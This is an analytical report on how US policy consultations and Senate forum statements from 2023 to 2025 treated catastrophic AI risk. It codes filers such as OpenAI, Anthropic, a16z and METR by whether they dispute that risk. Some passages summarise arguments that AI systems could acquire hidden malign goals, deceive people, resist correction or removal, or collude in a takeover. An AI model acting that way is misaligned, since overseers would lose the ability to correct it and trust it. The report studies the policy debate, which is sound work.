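NTIA treated catastrophic risk unevenly. It discussed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at some length, and stated that no current model helped with them more than information already on the internet did, though future models might. It also wrote that the difference between open models and other sources "remains unclear", which is harder to reconcile with its unqualified statement about current models.

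NTIA addressed loss of control in an endnote, calling it an "as-yet speculative risk" that would probably require abilities beyond those of known systems. It said it could not discuss the risk in more depth because AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal, could not yet carry out complex tasks independently. Under the codebook, most of this would count as a claim about present models only. NTIA supported it with an article and a research survey, and cited no filer. If the docket contained a careful rebuttal of the case for loss of control, NTIA didn't use it here, where it would have been most useful.

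### Premises that were already changing in 2024

Some facts underlying the debate changed within months. Biden's order defined the models at issue partly by size, as having at least tens of billions of parameters. In July 2024, NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order, was too small to meet that definition. Yet it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which did meet the definition, on a number of benchmarks.

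NTIA's doubts about misuse also reflect when they were written. It suggested, for example, that hackers might not want to spend time and money building open models into their methods. NTIA admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. Anyone who cites the report today needs newer tests to show that its claims about weapons, hacking and agents still hold.

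## What was argued in the 2025 AI Action Plan consultation and later dockets

Just over six months after NTIA's report, the White House asked for ideas on its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. Three groups have studied them. IFP sorted the proposals in the responses by topic. In the Harvard working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to label each comment with "worldviews". IAPP compared the organisations' comments with the plan the White House released in July 2025. None of the three recorded whether commenters disputed catastrophic risk.

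| Study | Responses covered | What the researchers classified | What the results cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | All 10,068, mainly the 721 from organisations | 4,784 proposals, by topic | Why filers made each proposal |
| Carvão and colleagues | 9,583 by language model, 45 by close reading | Worldviews, usually two per comment | Whether filers thought the danger was real |
| IAPP | About 755 from organisations | Common themes | How many filers held each view |

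### Proposals without their reasons

IFP sorted the proposals into 20 topics, and a proposal could fall under several. Infrastructure came up in 1,129 proposals (24%), gathering evidence of AI risks in 605 (13%), export controls in 194 and open-source AI in 156. The companies that build the most advanced models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement. They tended to avoid the topics of gathering evidence of risks and of ethics and civil rights.

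This finding is about what developers left out, so it can't show whether they thought the danger was real. It also describes a tendency in a small group. Anthropic (2025) is a clear exception, since its first request was for more government capacity to test powerful models for dangerous abilities.

A database of proposals also doesn't show when groups make similar proposals for different reasons. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, so that officials could learn whether new models help people build weapons. According to a round-up of submissions in Just Security, an online policy journal, the Center for Data Innovation wanted to keep the institute because it thought states would otherwise write conflicting rules. Only Anthropic's proposal is evidence of concern about mass-casualty weapons.

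Two of the three studies come from participants in the consultation. IFP (2025) filed a response of its own, and so did IAPP.

### What the Harvard labels measure

Carvão and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash choose two of six labels for each comment:

- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Open AI innovators want open models and shared data.
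- Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Supporters of public interest AI want to protect rights and public welfare.
- National security hawks see AI as a strategic asset in competition between countries.

There is no label for people who think catastrophe is unreal. Someone who wrote that extinction is a myth and that the government should cut red tape would probably count as an accelerationist, and so would someone who feared extinction but wrote only about cutting red tape.

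The paper's main finding about risk is that the industry's submissions largely lacked safety advocacy, with Anthropic a notable exception. A company that doesn't ask for safety measures may still believe in the danger, so this is again evidence only of silence. Carvão and colleagues also named Intel as a safety advocate because it wanted hardware that keeps data secure during processing. Such hardware can protect a hospital's records or a company's model from thieves, but the paper quotes nothing from Intel about catastrophe.

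The national security label is broad. Carvão and colleagues told Gemini to use it for any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition, including talk of an AI race or export controls. The government had asked how to sustain American "dominance", and many filers answered in those terms. Carvão and colleagues place both Meta and Anthropic among the hawks, although Meta opposed export controls on open models and Anthropic wanted to restrict exports of certain model weights.

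Carvão and colleagues' "civil society" group is broader still. It includes individuals, universities, advocacy groups, trade associations, and large companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The group accounts for 9,318 of the 9,583 labelled comments, so their charts of civil society mostly reflect artists and other individuals. Based on IFP's count, private citizens make up about 95% or more of the group, and most of them wrote about copyright. But the text describing what civil society wants relies mainly on 14 submissions from universities, think tanks, non-technology companies, and advocacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

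Gemini also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". It could easily have discarded a one-line comment dismissing extinction too. Researchers can apply very different standards when judging which comments have substance. IFP estimated that more than 8,300 individual submissions had little substance, about 17 times as many as Gemini discarded.

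Another 463 comments got only one valid label. Many of the people who wrote them dismissed AI as overhyped, yet wanted stricter rules or even a halt to development. Looking for doubts about how powerful AI is only among opponents of regulation would miss these people, though calling AI overhyped isn't the same as disputing that it could cause a catastrophe.

The paper is a good source of quotations from submissions, but the quotations need checking. Carvão and colleagues report Anthropic's warning that the theft of a single model could "collapse the export control regime". In the version on its own website, Anthropic wrote that a theft could "significantly harm" the regime. Carvão and colleagues also describe Anthropic as advocating mandatory testing for dangerous abilities, but Anthropic wanted a requirement only "if there is evidence" that AI systems pose critical national security risks,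 and said the government first had to be able to produce such evidence.

### What IAPP found in the final plan

IAPP's study is less formal and uses words such as "many" and "some" instead of counts. It found that some organisations put innovation first and others wanted more federal guardrails, though even the first group saw some need for them. Many asked for rules on high-risk uses of AI, roughly like those in the European Union's AI Act. The 28-page plan contained no such rules, and it also left out copyright and federal privacy law, two of the most common subjects in the comments.

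In this debate, a "high-risk use" usually means something like software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so references to high-risk uses don't show widespread acceptance of catastrophic risk. According to an earlier IAPP article, for example, IBM wanted policymakers to look at AI that makes a "consequential decision", meaning one with significant legal or material effects on a person.

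### Eight submissions under the codebook

The table applies the codebook to eight submissions. Alliance for the Future is an advocacy group that wants faster AI development, and METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The rows for Meta, METR and the Center for AI Policy are based on excerpts, while the row for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is based on the firm's own summary and quotations from its filing. As in the 2024 table, the filers are hand-picked.

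| Filer | Main argument | Direct dispute | Other statements about catastrophic risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Competitiveness: state laws help China | None | Says advanced models worsen weapons risks | Pages 1–15 |
| Google | Competitiveness: rules could cost America its lead | None | Wants research on weapons risks | Pages 1–9 |
| Meta | Competitiveness: limits on open models help China | None | None | Excerpts |
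| a16z | Cost: rules on development hurt start-ups | Unsupported, grade 1, borderline | None | Summary and excerpts |
| Alliance for the Future | Competitiveness: America must keep its technological lead | Unsupported, grade 2 | None | Most of the text |
| Anthropic | Supports testing and export controls | None | Accepts weapons risks | Pages 1–8 |
| Center for AI Policy | Supports rules for the most dangerous models | None | Wants drills for AI-driven attacks | Excerpts |
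| METR | Supports standards for AI developers | None | Accepts loss of control | Excerpts |

Filers who opposed regulation and said nothing about catastrophe were easy to find. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, for example, argued mainly that the government shouldn't try to remove ideological bias from AI and that tariffs would hurt American AI.

### Whether anyone argued that the fear was speculative

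In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised the firm's submission. They wanted the government to punish people who break the law with AI, instead of burdening developers with requirements "based on speculative fear".

In support of this proposal, they argued that complicated rules would help larger competitors, since some start-ups have no lawyer on staff. They also wrote that American law has long governed how people use technology rather than how companies make it, and that rules on development don't directly protect consumers. None of these reasons shows that the fear is speculative, and the argument would be just as strong without the phrase. The passages Carvão and colleagues quote from the full filing don't justify it either.

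It is also unclear which fears the firm meant. *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*, a16z's longer statement of the same position, lists fraud, civil rights violations and sharing intimate images without consent as its examples of misuse, none of which comes close to a catastrophe.

a16z had drawn a similar contrast elsewhere. The headline of an essay by Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, called for policy based on evidence instead of "existential angst" (Casado, 2024). But the firm's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists protection against "catastrophic cyber and national security risks" among nine priorities.

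In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google came close to disputing the risks when it wrote that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored how misguided regulation can harm innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. Google was criticising how officials divided their attention, which is compatible with thinking that the risks are serious. Elsewhere it asked for research partnerships on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. But it opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models, which many people worried about catastrophe want.

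The clearest dispute is in Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025). The group wrote that extreme scenarios, such as AI becoming an uncontrollable existential threat, "are not backed by evidence". Its case goes roughly like this:

1. Printing, electricity, cars and other new technologies transformed society almost entirely for the better.
2. There have always been people who claimed that this time was different and that someone had to stop the new technology.
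3. The research behind the current warnings comes from a tiny group and consists largely of "rigged experiments".
4. The people who spread the warnings want to restrict AI for ideological reasons or to hold back their competitors.

The first two points support low expectations of disaster, but this list of past technologies could never include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to add it. A list of technologies that people survived will therefore always look reassuring. The list also leaves out nuclear weapons, which governments considered dangerous enough to control strictly. Alliance for the Future mentions nuclear technology only as an example of regulation that halted the building of power plants.

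The third point would be a serious objection if the group had supported it. The group didn't name an experiment or explain how the researchers had rigged one, so officials had nothing to check. The dispute gets grade 2 because it comes with a reason. It could have reached grade 3 if the group had shown that the design of a well-known experiment on AI deception guaranteed the result. The fourth point is an attack on motives, which the codebook counts as "other objection".

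The group wrote that people can "only speculate" about AI's risks, often inaccurately, but also that the risks of premature regulation "vastly outweigh" those of free development. It is hard to know that the risks of regulation are larger if nobody can estimate the risks of free development. The group could reply that the burden of proof is on those who want rules, but that leaves open how dangerous AI is.

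The dispute takes up two paragraphs of a long submission that is mostly about military strength, industry, open models, state laws and foreign treaties. If those paragraphs were removed, officials would need hardly any changes to the rest.

### How filers used competition with China

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open-weight model, and filers cited it to support different policies. OpenAI (2025) took it as a sign that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that it showed what happens when a country fails to prioritize competitiveness. Meta warned that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Anthropic used it to argue for government testing.

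OpenAI gave the most detailed account of how regulation could help China. American states were considering laws that would impose costs on AI companies. It argued that these laws, though meant to apply to everyone, would give Chinese companies an advantage because officials could enforce them more easily against American companies. OpenAI called this "regulatory arbitrage" and asked the federal government to protect American companies from it.

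The strength of this argument depends on the size of the costs, which OpenAI didn't estimate. It cited 781 AI-related bills proposed in the states that year, but companies only have to comply with bills that pass, and IAPP pointed out that not all of these contained requirements for the private sector. A full assessment would also include the laws' benefits, since a state law that prevented even one major attack might be worth a modest loss of speed.

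OpenAI told the White House that the industry was approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and that it saw no reason for progress to stop soon. It would therefore have had trouble arguing that the danger was far off. In one bullet point, it also accepted that advanced models worsen some national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wanted companies to work with the government on these risks voluntarily.

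Meta focused mainly on open models, which it said are essential for beating China because developers around the world will build on whichever models they can get. Meta didn't mention, as Platformer noted, that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. It therefore left out the obvious objection that rivals can use open models too.

Anthropic accepted the goal of staying ahead of China but wanted more controls. It asked the government to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and to consider tightening a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 advanced chips without review. It also proposed that countries at high risk of chip smuggling sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Under the codebook, these are not competitiveness arguments,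 because Anthropic was asking for rules rather than objecting to them, although a search for "China" would still group Anthropic with Meta.

### What the preemption argument contains

Requests for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, usually combined arguments about cost, competitiveness and jurisdiction. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, warned about the cost to start-ups of a "50-state AI regulatory morass", according to Carvão and colleagues. OpenAI mainly cited competition with China. Google made the jurisdiction argument, writing that action on state laws affecting the most advanced models "is properly a federal prerogative". In its filing, a16z said that the federal government should take the lead because the market for AI models is national and involves interstate commerce.

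Someone who fears a catastrophe could agree with much of this. A dangerous model can be copied across state lines in seconds, so a single strong federal law might well protect people better than fifty state laws. The key issue is what the filer wants to replace the state laws with.

OpenAI wanted voluntary cooperation in which participating companies would get protection from liability, including from state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Its example was SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on catastrophic harms, so it was asking for relief from the kind of state law most concerned with catastrophe. It gave competition and uncertainty as its reasons and did not deny that the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent were real.

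Other filers wanted more demanding federal rules. According to IAPP, the American Bankers Association told the White House that federal legislation would build trust, and offered bank supervision as a model. Recording only that both the association and OpenAI wanted federal rules to replace a patchwork of state laws would miss this difference.

The White House office that ran the consultation couldn't grant preemption by itself, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it would take an act of Congress. Alliance for the Future suggested attaching conditions to federal grants instead, so that states would avoid broad AI rules. The final plan contained a similar idea, directing federal agencies with money for AI to consider a state's regulatory climate when deciding where to spend it. IAPP listed this among ideas that came mainly from the administration. The comments don't disprove that, but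 at least one filer had proposed the idea four months earlier.

### What filers said about catastrophe itself

Filers who took catastrophic risk seriously also adapted their arguments to the administration's priorities. Anthropic presented weapons risks as a national security issue. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, both in Anthropic's own tests and in exercises with the American and British safety institutes. It also found that DeepSeek R1 answered most questions about weaponizing biology, even when the person asking was clearly malicious.

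Neither finding shows that a catastrophe was close. Anthropic itself wrote that R1 did not demonstrate abilities that directly mattered for national security, and a model that answers every question is dangerous only if its answers are good enough to help. But these were specific claims about named models, which a sceptical filer could have tried to rebut. Filers had little chance to do so in the docket, because the White House published the responses in April, after the deadline. They could reply only to submissions that someone had posted early.

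Anthropic wrote almost nothing about loss of control, though it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and to work on their own for days or weeks. It came closest in the last item of a list on security, where it suggested that the government study how to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, meaning ones that act with little supervision. Since Anthropic, which Carvão and colleagues called the most vocal safety advocate, gave the subject only half a sentence, other companies' silence about it is weak evidence that they didn't believe in the risk.

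METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that AI systems will plausibly end up with unintended or malign goals, hide them, and resist attempts to remove them. It also warned that AI systems were getting better at AI research, which could create a destabilising feedback loop. By comparison, METR's requests were modest. It asked for better security at American AI companies and formal standards for how and when developers should measure certain properties of their systems.

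Other supporters of regulation stayed closer to the administration's language. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) cited an article about experts' fears of an AI-engineered pandemic. But it described its proposals as ways to make AI a source of national strength and to serve the administration's goals of security, human flourishing and competitiveness.

The Center for AI Policy told the White House that most AI systems, especially smaller ones, were "relatively benign" and posed no major national security risk. The group was explaining why rules should apply only to the largest models, though an automated search might flag the remark as disputing AI risk. It also wanted an emergency preparedness programme to run realistic simulations of AI-driven drone and cyber attacks and require developers to respond, according to Just Security.

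The word "existential" can also mislead. A group at Harvard's Allen Lab warned that AI's ability to manipulate voters would "pose an existential challenge to free societies". The group was warning about democracy, not mass death or machines escaping control.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, is another borderline case. It asked for standards that cover catastrophic risks and current ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It wanted officials to deal with both, so this isn't a displacement argument. But the group opposed restrictions on open models, writing that they "would not improve public safety". This is a claim about whether a rule would work, so it belongs under "other objection".

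### Dockets after the Action Plan

NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* records that in the spring of 2025 the government asked how to rewrite its AI research plan, which sets federal priorities for the next three to five years. The stated purpose was to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI", but people worried about catastrophe could at least ask for research on controlling AI.

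The autumn request on regulatory reform was narrower. It sorted the rules that hinder AI into five kinds of barrier: regulatory mismatch, structural incompatibility, lack of clarity, direct hindrance and organisational factors. The International Center for Law & Economics' response listed these and based its analysis on three economic propositions. Anyone who considered a rule necessary to protect against disaster would have had to argue against the request's premise.

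Excerpts from other responses to the White House that autumn show similar priorities. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favours limited government, welcomed the end of Biden's executive order and the return to policies that would keep America's competitive edge. In October, OpenAI (2025) concentrated on energy and how AI could help run the electricity grid. In a separate consultation on American science that winter, a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) asked the government to prioritise start-ups, which the firm calls "Little Tech".

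The main difference from 2024 is that opponents of regulation no longer had to compare risks, as many had done in their comments to NTIA, and could go straight to costs, competition and electricity. If few filers in the autumn docket directly disputed the danger, that would therefore be very weak evidence of whether they believed in it.

The 2026 inquiry into AI agents by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a more promising place to look for arguments about loss of control. NTIA set that subject aside in 2024 because agents could not yet carry out complex tasks on their own. Any filers who still found loss of control far-fetched in 2026 would have been commenting on agents that companies were already selling.

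## Written statements to the Senate's 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios

On December 6, 2023, four senators held a meeting called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its subject was catastrophic risk, so participants, unlike most filers in the Action Plan docket, had an obvious reason to give their views on it. Their written statements give some idea of what critics of regulation say about the danger when asked.

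The meeting was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Axios (2023) described the forums as closed-door sessions. They weren't formal hearings, although one participant's statement has the word "hearing" on its cover page. The four senators later wrote in their roadmap for AI policy that the forums complemented committee hearings, and that they had acted as moderators so that experts could challenge each other candidly. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reconstructs part of the discussion from interviews with attendees.

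The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* contains written statements from fifteen of the forum's seventeen participants. The other two participants were Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology at Georgetown University. The hosts had asked for statements of up to five pages in advance. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass even the smartest people. He set aside one hour to discuss risks and one to discuss solutions.

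### Coding the statements

Six statements clearly accept the risk. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) warned that losing control of powerful AI could endanger all of humanity. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), by a computer scientist at Berkeley, also included extinction among the possible outcomes. Malo Bourgon is CEO of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. His *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build such AI before they solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want.

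Two of the six worked for leading AI companies. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2023) described models that could cause large-scale devastation, either because terrorists misuse them or because they act against their designers' intent. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023), writing for OpenAI, listed four areas of catastrophic risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act autonomously. The sixth to accept the risk, Casagrande (2023), discussed only the misuse of biology in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*.

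Two of the six statements also contain claims that apply only to present models. Bourgon, the most pessimistic of the twelve authors coded below, wrote that present-day systems "do not pose an existential threat", and Kaplan wrote that they were not an imminent concern.

The *AI Insight Forum Statement* from Fidutam, a civil society group, belongs in two categories of argument. Fidutam called artificial general intelligence (AGI) an increasingly plausible doomsday scenario, but complained that money spent on long-term risks diverts support from groups fighting discriminatory software. It then told Congress to reject the choice between near-term and long-term risks as false.

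In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, Titus (2023) wanted to know how much AI adds to existing biological risks. This isn't a marginal-risk argument under the codebook, since he never said the added risk is small. He thought officials could overreact to a false alarm or miss a real threat. His main worry was that unnecessary restrictions would slow medicine and food production, so his main code is cost.

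Only one of the twelve authors ignored the forum's subject. Balasubramaniyan (2023), in *Statement of Vijay A. Balasubramaniyan*, wrote about deepfakes, which his company detects. He said they could cause the most significant harm of all the potential risks of generative AI. Taken literally, this ranks deepfakes above extinction, which he never mentioned.

The remaining statements were sceptical. Ng (2023) disputed the danger directly in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, as did Casado (2023) in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*. Omaar (2023) criticised how people talk about the danger, and whether she also disputed it is a matter of judgement.

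| Author | Position on catastrophic risk | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Accepts: loss of control and misuse | Developers should have to prove that powerful AI is safe |
| Russell | Accepts: up to extinction | Developers should have to prove safety before release |
| Bourgon | Accepts: extinction likely without alignment | Countries should agree not to build smarter-than-human AI yet |
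| Kaplan | Accepts, for future systems | Safety measures should get stricter as models get more dangerous |
| Mądry | Accepts | Developers should measure and forecast the risk |
| Casagrande | Accepts: biological misuse | Developers should test models for help with weapons |
| Fidutam | Accepts; also displacement | Fixing present harms will help with later ones |
| Titus | Argues something else | Cost: hasty rules could hold back medicine and food production |
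| Omaar | Argues something else; borderline dispute | Religious language gets in the way of studying the risks |
| Ng | Disputes: unlikely, grade 3; also displacement | Fears of catastrophe are overhyped |
| Casado | Disputes: unsupported, grade 1; also displacement | Cost: rules on open-source AI would favour big companies |
| Balasubramaniyan | Does not address it | Deepfakes undermine trust online |

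Seven of the twelve authors accept the risk, two dispute it, two argue something else and one doesn't address it. Direct disputes make up 17% of these statements, or 25% if Omaar's counts as one. The table leaves out three published statements, by Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia, Janet Haven of the research group Data & Society, and Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics. Depending on what those three wrote and whether Omaar's counts, the number of disputes among all fifteen could be from two to six.

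### Omaar's case against "God-like AI"

Omaar submitted her statement as an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. A summary on the Center for Data Innovation's website, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, describes her as the Center's own analyst. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most doomsday scenarios depend on what the investor Ian Hogarth called "God-like AI", a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world.
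2. Such a system could hypothetically destroy humanity in three ways: by accident, through misuse, or by destabilising relations between states.
3. People accuse scientists of "playing God" to convey a story about reckless scientists, and the phrase isn't a statement of fact.
4. Physicists faced the same accusation over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.
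5. The collider did no such thing, and stopping the research would have been a mistake.
6. Experts disagree about AGI and policymakers can't know who is right, so they still have to contend with the potential risks.

Omaar gave an example of each of the three dangers in the second step. An AI whose goals differ from ours might launch military weapons, a terrorist might get a language model to reveal how to design a pathogen, and an AI that tracks a rival's nuclear forces might upset the balance of deterrence. She rejected the religious language and the idea of halting research because of what might happen one day, but she didn't argue that any of these dangers was unlikely.

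The collider comparison makes the statement a borderline dispute. It suggests that AGI will turn out to be just as harmless, but Omaar gave no technical reason why it should. She also took back much of that suggestion in her sixth step.

She took the possibility of AGI seriously, but doubted that an international panel modelled on the UN's climate panel would work, because research on AI safety is still too thin to support a solid consensus. She suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The institute would define AGI, test for signs of it, and plan for the day someone builds it.

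### Ng's estimate of one in ten million

The fullest direct dispute is by Ng, an investor and managing general partner of AI Fund. He wrote that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction, and that most arguments for one boil down to "it could happen". He recommended breaking each catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step, and multiplying. For an AI takeover that causes extinction within 100 years, he used three steps:

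- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 0.1%, because today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it. He put this at less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons. He put this at less than 1% too, since such weapons have strong safeguards.

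The product of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01 is one in ten million. At that rate, AI takeover would cause extinction about once in a billion years on average.

Ng's statement is a grade 3 dispute because he named steps in the case for catastrophe and said why each would probably fail. None of the twenty comments in the 2024 and 2025 tables clearly reached that grade. His statement is also the only entry in the three tables whose main argument is that the danger is unlikely.

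The method is useful because readers can see exactly where they disagree, but the result depends almost entirely on three guesses. Guesses of 5%, 20% and 20%, none of them extreme, would give a result of one in 500, which is 20,000 times Ng's figure. The second and third probabilities also have to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If developers train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that makes one go rogue may also be present in the systems that are supposed to stop it. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but he still considered the risk "vanishingly small".

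He also offered psychological and financial explanations for the fear: people tend to overestimate very small probabilities, large companies might want rules that keep out competitors, and non-profits can raise money to fight imaginary dangers. Overestimation would explain why people fear a tiny risk, but it doesn't show that this risk is tiny. The other two explanations are attacks on the motives of companies and non-profits.

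Ng compared asking AI for help with a biological weapon to asking a chatbot how to win an Olympic medal. He argued that even with good advice, winning is hard, and so is the laboratory work needed for a weapon. Casagrande offered evidence on this point from his company, Gryphon Scientific, which had asked leading models several dozen questions about building a biological weapon, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time. One scientist on his staff, who had worked with a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common laboratory problems at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

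Casagrande also described an experiment by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams wrote plans for a biological attack. Teams with a language model did significantly better than teams with only the internet on the operational parts of the plan, but not on the science. The result was preliminary because there were few teams. The science finding supports Ng's argument for the models of 2023. Casagrande expected the next year's models to do better, because versions from several months or a year earlier had done significantly worse on the same kinds of questions.

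### Casado's paragraph on missing data

Casado, of Andreessen Horowitz, addressed doomsday risk in one paragraph of his statement. He wrote that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data", and that their warnings could lead to misguided rules and draw attention away from cybersecurity and consumer privacy. He didn't discuss a particular scenario. The rest of the statement covers the benefits of open-source software, the power of large companies, and competition with China.

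Supporters of safety rules often point out that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions. Casado later replied that recent advances had "now solved this problem". This could have been a much stronger objection, but he cited no research. Kaplan, whose company was researching the problem, called it very difficult in his own statement but said he was optimistic about it.

### Replies from Bengio, Russell and Bourgon

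All the authors wrote their statements before the forum, so none of these are direct replies, but several of Omaar's and Ng's premises come up in them.

Omaar's first premise was that most doomsday scenarios depend on God-like AI. Bengio thought a much more limited system could cause a catastrophe. An AI that can design a lethal, highly contagious virus would be very dangerous even if it struggled with other tasks. Omaar's own example of a terrorist tricking a language model doesn't seem to require God-like AI either.

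Russell made the case without religious language. He cited figures from the Hogarth article that Omaar criticised: computing budgets for the largest machine learning projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012, and eight organisations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop AGI. He described the danger as one of badly specified goals, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. He wrote that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learned to manipulate their users, and that a more intelligent system pursuing such a goal could also resist interference and deceive people.

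The collider comparison is weaker if developers don't understand AI as well as physicists understand their experiments. Bengio wrote that people understand current AI systems less well than the products of almost any other field of engineering. Bourgon explained that modern AI is closer to something grown than something built, because developers design a learning procedure that produces trillions of numbers nobody can interpret.

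Bourgon also claimed that loss of control will follow, and he supported this partly with his own analogy. Humans have driven many species extinct without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. The analogy shows how a more intelligent agent could be dangerous without malice, but not that AI systems will have conflicting goals. For that, Bourgon relied mainly on MIRI's judgement that alignment is nowhere near solved.

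Bengio gave more specific reasons. Someone might deliberately tell an AI to preserve itself, nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals reliably, and developers can't verify which goals their training has produced. The last point weakens Ng's first step, since a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Bengio partly agreed with Ng's second step. He proposed several publicly funded laboratories in different democracies, so that if one AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. But he thought governments would have to build that defence on purpose, and warned that rogue systems might form coalitions with other AIs.

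Omaar, Bengio and Russell accepted that the future is uncertain but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Omaar's institute would raise the alarm once AGI appeared. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they fully trained a dangerous system, as drug companies must before selling a drug. Ng took nearly the opposite view of the burden of proof, writing that he could no more prove AI won't kill everyone than prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract murderous aliens.

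### Answers in the room

Schumer began the discussion by giving each participant thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to a disastrous and a good outcome from AGI. Russell told Miller that "a number of people" had said zero. No author in the table wrote zero in their statement, and even Ng said he couldn't rule out extinction.

Omaar told Miller that her p(doom) for AGI was about the same as for other hypothetical but unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole. That is much closer to a direct dispute than anything in her statement. Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits. This is compatible with his statement, in which he called extinction the most likely outcome if smarter-than-human AI comes before alignment.

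Russell also said that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Miller reports only a few of the answers, so outsiders can't check this. Kaplan and Mądry had a financial interest too, and both acknowledged the risk in writing.

The official summary, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (Schumer, 2023), does not reflect the disagreement. In it, Schumer said he thought everyone could agree that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk.

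### How the question changed what people wrote

Four of the twelve authors (Ng, Casado, Omaar and Titus) mainly warned against alarm or hasty rules. Two of the four clearly disputed the danger, and a third came close to doing so. No comparable share has been measured for any docket, but three organisations wrote for both the forum and the 2025 Action Plan docket.

Andreessen Horowitz's Casado stated his disagreement in the opening paragraph of his 2023 statement, but the firm's 2025 recommendations mention "speculative fear" only in passing. Anthropic's Kaplan described models that might cause destruction on their own and research on how deception develops in them, but in 2025 the company gave loss of control half a sentence. OpenAI's Mądry devoted his whole statement to catastrophic risk, which the company's 2025 response covered in one bullet point.

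The sceptical firm and the two worried companies therefore all wrote less about catastrophe when officials asked about something else. The wording of the request is probably part of the reason, but the administration had also changed, and different people wrote the later documents.

The forum's percentages are even less reliable as a guide to what experts or companies believe. The hosts chose the participants, and Schumer called a balanced group "a top priority" in his opening statement for the sixth forum, a month earlier (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). If the hosts also wanted balance at the eighth, the share of sceptics partly reflects how many they decided to invite. With only twelve statements, adding one more sceptic like Casado would raise the share of clear disputes from 17% to 23%.

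## What witnesses said about catastrophic risk in hearings, 2023 to 2026

While the Insight Forums met behind closed doors, congressional committees held public hearings on AI. The transcripts include both questions and answers, so readers can see who brought up catastrophic risk and how the witness responded.

### Coding a hearing

The unit of analysis is one witness at one hearing. A coder codes the witness's prepared text and answers to questions separately. For each passage about catastrophe, the coder also records whether the witness, a member of Congress or another witness raised the subject.

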